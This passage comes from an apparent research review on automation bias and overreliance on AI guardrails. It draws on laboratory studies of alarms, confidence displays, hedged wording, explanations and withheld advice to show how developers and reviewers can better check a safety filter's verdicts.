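The damage would be greater with the guardrail from the earlier example. A reviewer who matched probabilities without reading the messages would act on about 48% of the flags and dismiss the rest, including about 471 of the 900 correct ones. She would let through almost five times as many harmful requests as the 100 the guardrail missed.

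Reading the flagged messages is the obvious remedy, and experiments suggest that it works. Manzey and colleagues gave 256 people a quality-control task with an alarm, alongside other work, and varied the share of alarms that were true from 10% to 90%. When participants couldn't check the alarms, most left many unanswered once half or fewer were true. They did this far less when they could look at the underlying data, even if looking took extra effort, though the benefit depended on how much other work they had. A review queue that shows the flagged message should therefore produce less of a cry-wolf effect than a log that shows only the word "unsafe".

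In theory, false alarms reduce only people's compliance with alarms, while misses reduce only their reliance on the system's silence, so they go back to inspecting the raw data. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) explains that safety engineers usually set alarm thresholds low to avoid misses. As a result, people doubt the system's alarms but trust its silence. The evidence that the two effects are separate is mixed. Manzey and colleagues list several studies that support it and several in which false alarms weakened both compliance and reliance, including the experiment with the blurred digits.

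### Separating automation bias from anchoring

A person can follow a machine's advice completely or only shift their own judgement towards it. Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one receives, such as a suggested number. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured anchoring separately from automation bias. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate beside each image. They made half of their estimates in each round under time pressure.

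The study counted automation bias only when an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of 25%, a cut-off used in genetic testing, and her final answer was on the wrong side after she saw a wrong AI estimate. For anchoring, it used a statistical model to work out how much weight she gave to the AI's number and to her own first estimate. If the true figure is 20% and an expert moves from 22% to 31% because the AI says 40%, she has crossed the cut-off, and her answer counts as automation bias. If the true figure is 60% and she moves from 55% to 65% because the AI says 75%, only the anchoring measure captures this shift, because she stays on the correct side of the cut-off.

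Automation bias occurred in about 7% of the estimates made with AI help. Rosbach and colleagues report that a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues found a similar rate, 6–11%, across several medical specialties. The 7% seems low partly because it is a share of all aided estimates, including those where the AI was right. Anchoring was more widespread, and the AI's number influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate. Time pressure increased this influence. It also made the errors caused by automation bias larger, though not more frequent.

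Neither measure shows how much harm the AI did. The experts were more accurate overall with its help, and Rosbach and colleagues note that moving about halfway towards independent advice is often sensible. Some of the 7% may also be ordinary variation, since experts can judge a difficult image differently on another day and no group repeated the task without AI for comparison.

Anchoring could still be a serious problem when an integrator tests her own filter. If her annotators see the filter's score before they read a message, their labels may shift towards the filter's output. The filter would then look more accurate than it is.

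### Workload, effort and accountability

Workload is among the best-supported explanations, as the gauge experiments show. But Rosbach and colleagues point to automation bias in people who had only one task, and suggest that people may also check less when the machine's output is hard to verify.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. This seems to conflict with Manzey and colleagues, whose participants verified alarms even when it took more effort. But those participants had to respond to the alarm in some way, whereas an annotator can finish an item by leaving the suggestion alone. A developer who accepts what a guardrail passes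 is closer to the annotator. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) adds that explanations reduce overreliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the task alone, but can increase it in other cases.

Studies conflict on whether making people accountable reduces automation bias. *Check the box!*, a study of personnel selection, cites a flight simulation in which responsibility for overall performance or accuracy did reduce it. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make airline pilots more accountable, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but that may be because careful pilots feel more accountable. Telling a developer that she is responsible for a filter's mistakes may therefore have little effect if she doesn't already feel responsible for them.

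Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students working in pairs were as prone as students working alone to overlook events the system didn't announce (errors of omission) and to follow its wrong instructions (errors of commission). Teaching some of the students about automation bias beforehand reduced errors of commission but not of omission. This result is more hopeful than Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training and instructions can't prevent the bias. A warning about the bias may persuade a reviewer to question a guardrail's flags, but the harmful messages that the guardrail passes never come up for review.

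People also rely too little on good aids and too much on bad ones. Wiczorek and Meyer found this when they gave 80 students an aid for sorting products that was either clearly better or clearly worse at the task than they were. Telling the students after each decision whether they had been right improved their use of the better aid but didn't stop them from following the worse one. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat the aid as a teammate and divide the work without settling who is responsible for what. An integrator who tests carefully could likewise make her product less safe by adding a weak filter and letting its verdicts override better evidence from her own tests.

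### What must hold for developers

Most of the people in these studies sat at a screen, saw each alarm or suggestion as it arrived, and could compare it with other evidence. A developer who approves a coding agent's actions one at a time is in a similar position. The integrator with the homework app has code that handles the verdicts automatically, so fatigue and distraction don't affect how each one is handled.

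The attention experiments apply to a developer who integrates a guardrail only if her own checks compete with other work and she does fewer of them because the guardrail is there. Sampling messages the guardrail has passed certainly competes with building new features. But the students in the simulator stopped keeping track of a gauge within minutes, probably without deciding to. A developer who leaves sampling out of her plans makes a single choice that may last for months, and she may have good reasons for it. She can also write a test that runs automatically after every change and needs little further attention, which the students couldn't do. That could make the effect weaker among developers than in the laboratory.

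The cry-wolf effect only affects people who experience the false alarms. Reviewers who read a queue of flagged messages do, so the hospital and laboratory findings apply to them fairly directly. The integrator may hear about false alarms only through complaints. Users have a reason to complain when their harmless messages are blocked, but someone who gets a harmful request past the filter is unlikely to report it. Hearing mostly about false alarms, the integrator might raise the threshold or turn off a whole category. This is like a nurse disabling an alarm, except that the change affects every later request from every user.

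The size of the laboratory effects is harder to apply to guardrails, partly because the automation in the experiments failed more often. The gauge monitor missed between 2 and 7 malfunctions every ten minutes, and Skitka's aid failed on 12 events out of 100. In the earlier example, only one passed request in 981 was harmful. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency could remain a problem with automation that was 99% reliable or better, but they tested only up to 87.5%. The students could also look at gauges that were always right. An integrator has no such reference until somebody labels a sample of her traffic, so checking takes her far more work than a glance across the screen.

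## Does a yes-or-no verdict make people check less than a graded one?

A yes-or-no verdict generally doesn't make people check less than a graded one. When experimenters replaced yes-or-no alarms with graded ones, which use several levels to show how likely a real problem is, people usually responded to about as many alerts or fewer, but they made better choices about which ones to respond to.

A verdict's format includes the number of levels, how firmly the result is worded, and whether the tool announces every pass or shows a message only when it flags something. The evidence is strongest for the number of levels, where several experiments mostly agree. The evidence on announcing passes comes mainly from one study, but it matters more for overreliance because it concerns whether people catch what the tool has missed. The evidence on wording is weak. All of these experiments used laboratory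 volunteers, mostly students, and none tested developers.

### A message on every image or only on some

Many computer aids for reading mammograms mark suspicious areas, which draws the reader's eye away from the rest of the image. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested whether people would rely less on an aid that showed only a short message beside the image. Students at the University of Warwick each searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. The aid flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and wrongly flagged 90 of the 270 healthy images, so 18% of its flags were correct and 95% of the images it didn't flag were healthy. The students knew that the aid could be wrong, but not how often, and they got no feedback during the main test.

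The study consisted of four experiments with different messages:

| Experiment | Students | Message on a flag | Message on a pass | Images students reported as cancer | Share of those reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | "Cancer Present" | None | 16.7% | 67.6% |
| 2 | 39 | "Cancer Likely" | None | 16.5% | 61.0% |
| 3 | 38 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" | 15.5% | 64.6% |
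| 4 | 36 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" | 16.9% | 61.6% |

The differences in the last two columns are small enough to be due to chance, but errors varied more clearly with the aid's advice. Patterson and Kunar measured overreliance as the gap in errors between flagged and unflagged images. Across the four experiments, students missed more of the cancers that the aid had passed than of those it had flagged. They also reported cancer in healthy images more often when the aid had flagged them. Partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor explains once the other factors are set aside, was 0.11 for the gap in misses and 0.28 for the gap in false alarms.

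The gap in misses was larger when every image carried a message than when only flagged images did, and this was the strongest effect of format on misses in the study (partial eta squared = 0.19). Students who saw a message on every image also missed more cancers overall, although that effect was smaller (0.05). The gap was also larger with the firmer wording "present" than with "likely" (0.06), but wording made no significant difference to the total number of misses. Neither the wording nor showing a message on every image had a detectable effect on false alarms.

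Students were also less willing to report a cancer in an unflagged image when every image carried a message. They may have searched less carefully after reading "Cancer Absent", or searched just as carefully but wanted stronger evidence before contradicting it, and either would lead to more misses.

Someone who ignored the aid completely would have no gap, so a small gap is not always a good sign. In Experiment 2, students missed more of the cancers labelled "Cancer Likely" than of the cancers with no message, which is the opposite of overreliance. Patterson and Kunar could not explain this result. It makes overreliance look smaller both for "likely" and for messages shown only on flags, so the sizes of those two effects are uncertain. Participants missed the fewest cancers overall in Experiment 1, which used firm wording and showed no message on passes.

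The study also had no group that worked without an aid, so it can't show whether "Cancer Absent" made students perform worse than they would have alone. The comparison is between separate experiments, so differences between the groups of students could explain some of the result.

### Showing "safe" beside every message

Guardrail developers make a choice similar to the one between Experiments 1 and 3. If the homework app's review page shows the guardrail's "safe" beside every passed message, that label is the equivalent of "Cancer Absent". A page that marks only the flagged messages is closer to Experiment 1.

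The integrator's code still needs an explicit result for every call, because a missing result may mean that the check failed. But she doesn't need to see that result while she reads a sample of passed messages. She could store it in the log and hide it on the review page until she has made her own judgement. This takes almost no work, so one laboratory study is probably enough reason to try it.

People sometimes keep checking after a tool shows a pass. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer gave 72 students the blurred-digit task described earlier, but let them look at the image again before answering. Each time, a coloured bar showed either "target" or "no target". Students looked again more often after "no target" than after "target", especially when the experimenters described the task as cancer screening. They did so even when both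 results were right equally often, perhaps because missing a target felt worse than raising a false alarm.

The scoring made a second look worthwhile. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and looking again lost 2. If a second look always revealed the right answer, it would raise the expected score whenever more than 10% of the announcements were wrong, and in this experiment at least 20% were. With the guardrail from the earlier example, only about 0.1% of passes are wrong, so under the same scoring a second look would lower the expected score. The experiment shows that people will question an announced pass when errors are common and checking loses few points. It had no version in which the tool stayed silent on a pass, so it doesn't show whether people would have checked even more without the announcement.

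### Two, three or four levels

Researchers at the Technische Universität Berlin ran a series of experiments on the number of levels in a verdict, using a simulated chemical plant. Participants did subtractions to order chemicals while an automatic station tested containers of the finished product, 30% of which were faulty. A coloured light showed the station's verdict on each container, and the participant decided whether to click "repair". Participants earned 1.5 points for each correct order and lost 2 for each wrong decision about a container, so the two tasks competed for their attention.

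The binary alarm showed a red light for 68 of every 100 containers, and 43% of those alerts were correct. The graded alarms raised the same 68 alerts but sorted them by likelihood. The three-level alarm showed 16 red alerts (88% correct) and 52 yellow ones (29% correct). The four-level alarm split the yellow group into 18 amber alerts (50% correct) and 34 yellow ones (18% correct). Green meant "ok" in every version, so only the alerts were graded.

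*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk) summarises an earlier experiment in the series by Wiczorek and Manzey. Participants who couldn't inspect the containers acted on about 70% of the binary alarms. With a three-level alarm, they acted on 99% of the red alerts but only 31% of the yellow ones, or 47% of all alerts. People ignored more alerts overall with the graded alarm, but the cry-wolf effect was concentrated in the yellow alerts, which were usually right to ignore.

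Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk then compared two, three and four levels with 44 students, who again couldn't inspect the containers. The table gives the average number of alerts they acted on. The last two columns are estimates that assume students couldn't tell faulty containers from sound ones of the same colour.

| Alarm | Alerts acted on | Faulty containers repaired | Sound containers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
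| Two levels | 38 of 68 red | 16 | 22 |
| Three levels | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 52 yellow | 17 | 11 |
| Four levels | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow | 20 | 9 |

The students made significantly fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with two, and fewer still with four. They improved because they made fewer unnecessary repairs. The number of faulty containers they missed did not differ significantly between the alarms, so the small rise in the third column may be due to chance. If the same held for a guardrail, reviewers would block fewer harmless messages, with no clear reduction in the harmful ones they let through.

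The students with four levels treated yellow almost exactly like green and acted on most of the amber alerts. They may have merged the four levels into two, "act" and "ignore". *The more the better?* (Balaud and Manzey, 2015) compared three, four and five levels with 48 participants. They made more correct decisions with four or five levels than with three, but five was no better than four.

If people merge the levels anyway, a binary alarm with a higher threshold might work just as well. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) tested this in *Do we really need more stages?* by adding a strict binary alarm that showed red only where the four-level alarm would have shown red or amber. About 69% of its alarms were correct. On its own, it missed about 7 of the 30 faulty containers, compared with about 1 for the ordinary binary alarm.

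Participants with the strict alarm nevertheless missed the fewest faulty containers. They repaired the container at every red light and never at a green one, while most people with the ordinary alarm ignored some red lights. The four-level alarm also helped people tell faulty containers from sound ones better than the ordinary alarm did. Of the 14 people with the four-level alarm, 10 ignored nearly all the yellow alerts and seven acted on nearly all the amber ones. The three-level alarm showed no significant advantage this time, so the evidence that adding a single level helps is less consistent than the earlier experiments suggested.

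Part of the benefit of grading may therefore come from separating the doubtful alerts from the rest. An integrator whose reviewers have stopped taking flags seriously could try raising the threshold before she builds a more elaborate display. The filter would then miss more, and the reviewers' better attention might not make up for that in her product.

The strict alarm succeeded, but the participants who used it did exactly what the light indicated, so the station could have repaired the containers without them. They had no other information, so any departure from the light would have been a guess. A reviewer who sees the word "unsafe" but not the message is in the same position. Changing the number of levels can improve her guesses, but she can't correct the filter's mistakes without reading the message.

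### When people can look for themselves

In Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment, half of the 60 participants could click a "check" button and see a picture that showed for certain whether the container was faulty. This comes closest to testing whether a binary verdict reduces checking, and the result went the other way:

| Alarm | Alerts checked | Alerts acted on without checking |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 92% of red | 1% of red |
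| Three levels | 92% of yellow, 37% of red | 1% of yellow, 63% of red |

For every 100 containers, this comes to about 63 checks with the binary alarm and 54 with the graded one. Both groups made similarly few wrong decisions, and people with the graded alarm completed more orders. They saved time by accepting most red alerts without checking them, although about one in eight red alerts was false. Skipping those checks was reasonable because people lost only two points for an unnecessary repair. If a red alert led to suspending a customer's account, one error in eight could easily be too many.

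*Enhancing decision making by implementing likelihood alarm technology in integrated displays* (Clark and Bustamante, 2008) found a similar pattern in a flight simulation. Forty students kept an aircraft level and managed its fuel while an alarm system reported possible engine faults. When an alarm sounded, they could ignore it or acknowledge it to get more information about the engine. Some students had a binary alarm, and others had one that indicated how likely a fault was. About 10% of alarms were real for half of the students, and about 90% were real for the other half.

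The graded alarm made students better at choosing which alarms to investigate, especially when few were real. It did not affect how willing they were to investigate alarms in general. This supports the view that grading changes which alarms people check without increasing how many they check. The group with few real alarms is more relevant to guardrails because harmful requests are rare in most products.

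*Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, by Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, reports two studies in which participants could consult the underlying data. When the experimenters made checking the data more burdensome, people with graded alarms did no better than people with binary ones. Changing the proportions of the different alert types made no difference to performance either.

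This null result matters because checking a guardrail's flag often takes a lot of work. In the chemical plant, one click was enough. A developer checking a flagged command from a coding agent may have to read a long record of the agent's activity and still be unsure. Checking a short chat message in a review queue is much closer to the one-click check. The null result doesn't rule out a small benefit from graded verdicts when checks take a lot of work, but integrators have little evidence that grading helps under those conditions.

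None of these experiments shows whether grading would lead people to check more passes. The Berlin alarms used the same green light for every pass, whether it was clear-cut or close to triggering an alert. A developer worried about harmful messages getting through would want to tell those cases apart, so grading "safe" verdicts might help her more than grading "unsafe" ones. It could also backfire if people stopped checking anything labelled "very likely safe".

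### Cautious wording

Patterson and Kunar's results give little reason to expect that replacing "unsafe" with "possibly unsafe" would make developers more careful. "Likely" narrowed the gap between flagged and unflagged cancers, but students distinguished cancers from healthy images slightly better with "present", and the odd result in Experiment 2 came with the cautious wording. The Berlin experiments can't separate the effect of cautious wording from the effect of additional levels, because they introduced both together. The yellow alert's text described the molecular weight as "possibly" or "potentially" too high, and people also learned in practice how often each colour was right.

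General warnings about an aid's mistakes may work if they are forceful. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023), participants read statements about the aid's benefits or drawbacks before they began. The statements had no effect in the first experiment. In the second, a stronger warning with stronger instructions reduced overreliance, and a third experiment found a similar result when cancers were rarer. A faint line at the bottom of a dashboard saying that the filter can make mistakes is probably closer to the statements in the first experiment.

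Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, varied how an aid expressed the strength of its evidence. Participants judged whether images contained more blue or more orange dots, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. Along with its verdict, the aid gave a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating or a description in words. People did about equally well with all four formats, and clearly worse than if they had combined the aid's judgement with their own efficiently. Since every format indicated the strength of the evidence, the experiments don't show whether doing so is better than giving a bare verdict. They suggest that integrators needn't spend long choosing between a phrase like "high confidence" and a number.

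### What the software does with the levels

People in the laboratory saw every light and decided how to respond. In most products, code makes that decision, and code that can only block or pass a message has to reduce any number of levels to two. It has to treat Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label, for example, as either safe or unsafe. A graded verdict can then affect how much people check only if the program sends some cases to a person or to a second check.

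In the earlier example, the guardrail flagged 1,890 of 100,000 requests, and 900 of those flags were correct. Suppose it sorted them into 600 strong flags, of which 540 were correct, and 1,290 weak flags, of which 360 were correct. The integrator could use the two levels in several ways:

| What the code does | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests let through | Requests a person reads |
|---|---|---|---|
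| Blocks all flags | 990 | 100 | 0 |
| Blocks strong flags and passes weak ones | 60 | 460 | 0 |
| Blocks strong flags and sends weak ones to a person | 60 | 100 | 1,290 |

Without a reviewer, the extra level only gives the integrator another place to put the threshold. The last row is better on both kinds of error, assuming that the reviewer never makes a mistake and that pupils can wait for her decision. If nobody can read 1,290 messages, a slower and more accurate model could do the second check, but its errors would need measuring too.

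In the last row, the 100 harmful requests that the guardrail never flagged still get through. To find some of them, the integrator would need to add a level below the threshold for the passed requests with the highest scores and send those to the reviewer too. This is worth doing only if misses are concentrated just below the threshold.

Which cases go to a reviewer may matter more than what she sees on her screen. In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and to give people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction. Most of the gain came from dividing the cases this way, and showing people the prediction added a negligible amount. Fact-checkers can research the claims they judge, so they are more like reviewers of chat messages than like someone approving an agent's command in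 a hurry. The finding suggests that the homework app's integrator should decide which messages a person will read before deciding how to label them.

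## Does showing uncertainty lead to better decisions?

Showing people an AI's uncertainty usually changes when they follow its answers, but often doesn't make their final decisions more accurate. It helps most when people know something the AI doesn't, or can easily look it up. Most of the experiments used paid online workers and short tasks. One tested programmers, and none tested people using a guardrail.

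### Confidence as a number

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in a 1994 census earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation. They gained 5 cents for a correct final answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one. After 20 practice cases, each worker completed 40 test cases. In each test case, they made a prediction before receiving any information from an AI model, then chose between their own prediction and the model's. Half of the workers also learned how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

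These figures were accurate, and the workers used them sensibly. Workers who saw the model's confidence chose its prediction more often than those who didn't when confidence was above 80%, and seemed to choose it less often when confidence was below 60%. Workers who didn't see the figure relied on the model about equally at every level of confidence.

However, their final answers were no more accurate. The workers were right 65% of the time on their own, and the model 75%. They were less accurate than the model at every confidence level, so a worker who rejected a doubtful prediction usually had no better answer. When the model was confident, the workers mostly agreed with it anyway, so showing its confidence could prevent few mistakes. Some workers knew each person's marital status when the model did not, but this made no significant difference to their accuracy. A larger experiment might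 still have found a small improvement.

People and an AI can do better together than alone if they make mistakes on different cases. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence were right 89% of the time. But no group saw the recommendation without the confidence figure, so the recommendation alone may explain the gain.

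In the homework app, a score of 60% beside a message therefore helps only if the reviewer can classify such messages more accurately than the filter. She might if she knows that the class is reading a play about a murder, but if she sees only the message, she may be no more accurate.

### Hedging in words

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the kind of phrases chatbots often use to express uncertainty. They asked 404 online workers eight yes-or-no medical questions, and the workers could use any source they liked. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half of the questions. For two of these groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

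| Group | Final answers that matched the AI's | Final answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Agreement was also lower and accuracy higher with impersonal hedges, but those differences could be due to chance. People without the AI still did best. When the AI was wrong, they were right about 65% of the time, compared with 33% for people who saw its answers without hedges.

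The experimenters put hedges on right and wrong answers alike, so the hedges contained no information about which answers were wrong. Accuracy must have risen because people became more cautious, which helped because the AI was wrong half the time. In the earlier example, the guardrail's passes are right 99.9% of the time, so a similar hedge would mostly lead people to recheck correct results.

Caution also helped because people could look for other evidence. In the first-person group, people said they had done their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. The students reading mammograms in Patterson and Kunar's experiments had nowhere else to look, which may be one reason "Cancer Likely" helped them less.

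The case for first-person wording is weaker than it appears in the table, since the two hedged groups didn't differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. Impersonal hedges had the larger effect on the answers they were attached to, lowering agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%, compared with a drop from 79.5% to 73.4% for first-person hedges. But when an answer without a hedge was wrong, the first-person group avoided the mistake 44% of the time, compared with 33% for the impersonal group. First-person hedges may have made people warier of the whole system, and people in that group were also less willing to use it again.

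Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of design advice for product builders, draws on this experiment to recommend first-person hedges such as "I am 60% confident that…". It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises builders to test them with their own users. The experiment provides stronger support for testing than for first-person wording.

The strength of the phrase matters much more. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer that began with a particular phrase:

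| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All of the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. With so few responses, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be chance, but the gap between the extremes is not. A guardrail that adds "certainly" to its verdicts for style could greatly increase people's reliance on them.

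### Highlighting the doubtful parts

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) highlighted individual parts of the code, because a confidence figure for a whole piece of code doesn't show a programmer where to look for a mistake. Thirty employees of a large technology company, all with some Python experience, each corrected three short, faulty programs written by OpenAI's Codex model. Each programmer corrected one program without highlights and one with each of two kinds of highlight, and had ten minutes per program.

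One kind of highlighting marked the words and symbols that Codex had given a low probability when it wrote them. The other marked those that a programmer would probably need to change. To predict these edits, the researchers had other programmers correct the same programs beforehand, and marked whatever at least four out of six had edited. Both kinds highlighted about the same amount of text.

| | No highlights | Low-probability code | Predicted edits |
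|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes per program | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Average characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Automatic tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |

Programmers worked significantly faster when highlights marked the code they were predicted to edit than when highlights marked low-probability code. With predicted edits highlighted, they also added significantly less code than they did without highlights. The difference in tests passed was not significant. Highlighting low-probability code gave no benefit over having no highlights.

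A low probability often means only that there were several good ways to continue. Codex could have given a new variable any of a dozen names, so each name had a low probability, although none would have been a mistake. It also assigned high probabilities to some plain errors, such as a keyword that doesn't exist in Python. One participant ignored all the probability highlights because so many seemed irrelevant.

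Highlights can also draw attention away from the rest of the code. In one program, the only edit the highlights predicted was to an extra zero. Deleting the zero was enough to pass the tests the programmers could run, but left a rarer error in place. Three of the nine people who saw this highlight submitted the program with the rarer error, and so did five of the 21 who didn't see it. Those three finished sooner than the other five, which may mean that they trusted the highlight to mark everything that needed fixing, but the numbers are far too small to be sure.

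The predicted edits were unusually good because they came from people who had already corrected the same programs. A real tool would have to learn from corrections to other programs. An integrator with a review queue collects similar data whenever a reviewer overturns a verdict, and could use it to highlight the kinds of phrases or commands where reviewers have disagreed with the guardrail. This would probably help more than highlighting text the model assigned a low probability.

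### Explanations

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether explanations would help people notice the AI's mistakes. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, and for the logic questions it gave a short argument. People who saw explanations weren't significantly more accurate than those who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, explaining only its chosen answer made people less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions but more accurate on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes on the book reviews.

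In another version, the AI also gave reasons for the alternative answer whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with it less in those cases, as intended, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve. Rejecting the AI's answer only helped if they then found the right one themselves.

More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw an AI's answer and then an explanation of it. They were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation, but their confidence rose. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. The published statistics imply only about 27 participants, so the study could have missed a small effect, but there is no sign of a large one.

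Explanations can reduce overreliance when they make the answer much easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its proposed route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could see the error.

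The drawn route did not change how often people accepted wrong suggestions in the small and medium mazes, but it made them accept fewer in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide. Those mazes took a lot of work to solve unaided, while following the line was still fairly easy. Later studies in the series found that explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to check, and that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when correct answers earned more money. Vasconcelos and colleagues concluded that overreliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against the consequences of being wrong.

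A guardrail's explanation can be just as easy to check. Suppose the homework app's filter flags the question "How do I kill a child process?" as violent. If the review page highlights "kill a child", a reviewer who knows that a process is a running program can quickly dismiss the flag. A paragraph on the dangers of violent content would take longer to read and might persuade her that the flag was right. Similarly, a link to the exact command that deleted a file would help a reviewer check a coding agent's long record. But wrong explanations in the maze always contained a visible error, while a guardrail's reasoning can sound convincing even when it is wrong.

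### Judging before seeing the answer

Designers can also delay the AI's advice so that people have to think for themselves. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs with 199 online workers. The workers looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and replaced it with something that tasted similar but contained fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

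In the table, "withheld advice" combines three designs. In the first, people made their own choice before seeing the AI's advice and could then change their minds. In the second, they had to click a button to see the advice, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. "Immediate advice" combines two ordinary designs that showed the advice and an explanation right away. One of these also gave a confidence figure when the AI was unsure.

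| | No AI | Immediate advice | Withheld advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Withholding the advice clearly reduced overreliance, though people given wrong advice still did much worse than people given none. Overall accuracy barely changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the first two rows imply that accuracy on the questions it got right fell from about 72% to 67%. People who had learned to resist bad advice may also have rejected some good advice, although a difference this small could be due to chance.

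If the loss is real, withholding advice becomes less worthwhile as the AI improves. With the same 19-point gain when the advice is wrong and 5-point loss when it is right, withholding advice would raise accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. A guardrail is wrong far less often than that when it passes a message. Withholding advice could still be worthwhile if missing a harmful message does much more damage than blocking a harmless one.

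The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer works better than waiting 30 seconds. The two ordinary designs didn't differ significantly either, so adding a confidence figure had no clear effect.

People found the designs that withheld advice more complex. They also rated them slightly lower for trust and for how much they would like to use the system, but these differences were not statistically significant. People who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy mental effort, whose share of fully correct answers after wrong advice rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

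Answering first can also make people less willing to change their minds. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants rated their confidence in their own view before they saw the AI's answer. For each extra point of confidence, the odds that they would adopt a conflicting AI answer were 42% lower. This is useful if confident people are usually right, but otherwise they lose the benefit of a better tool.

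### Why the joint result can stay the same

A second check adds little if it fails on the same cases as the first. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for this overlap between an AI that writes software and whoever checks its work. The same arithmetic works for a guardrail and a reviewer. Let *b* be the guardrail's chance of missing a particular harmful request, and *t* the reviewer's chance of missing it. The share of harmful requests that both miss is

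$$P(\text{both miss}) = \mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[t] + \text{Cov}(b,t)$$

The first term multiplies their average miss rates. The second, the covariance, is positive when both tend to have trouble with the same requests.

The guardrail in the earlier example missed 100 of 1,000 harmful requests. Suppose a reviewer reads all 1,000 and also misses 10%. If their errors were unrelated, about 10 requests would get past both. Now suppose 200 of the requests are hard to recognise, including all 100 that the guardrail missed. If the reviewer misses 30% of the hard requests and 5% of the easy ones, the reviewer's overall miss rate is still 10%, but about 30 requests get past both instead of 10.

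A perfect confidence display would direct the reviewer to the 200 hard requests, but she would still miss 30% of them unless she had more time or information. The pupil's earlier messages might help her more than a precise score. The workers in Zhang and colleagues' study also did badly on the cases where the model's confidence was low.

Seeing the machine's verdict first makes a person more likely to share its mistakes. Ghanem points out that someone who sees the verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check. Having the person judge first removes this influence, but requests that are hard for both the person and the machine remain hard.

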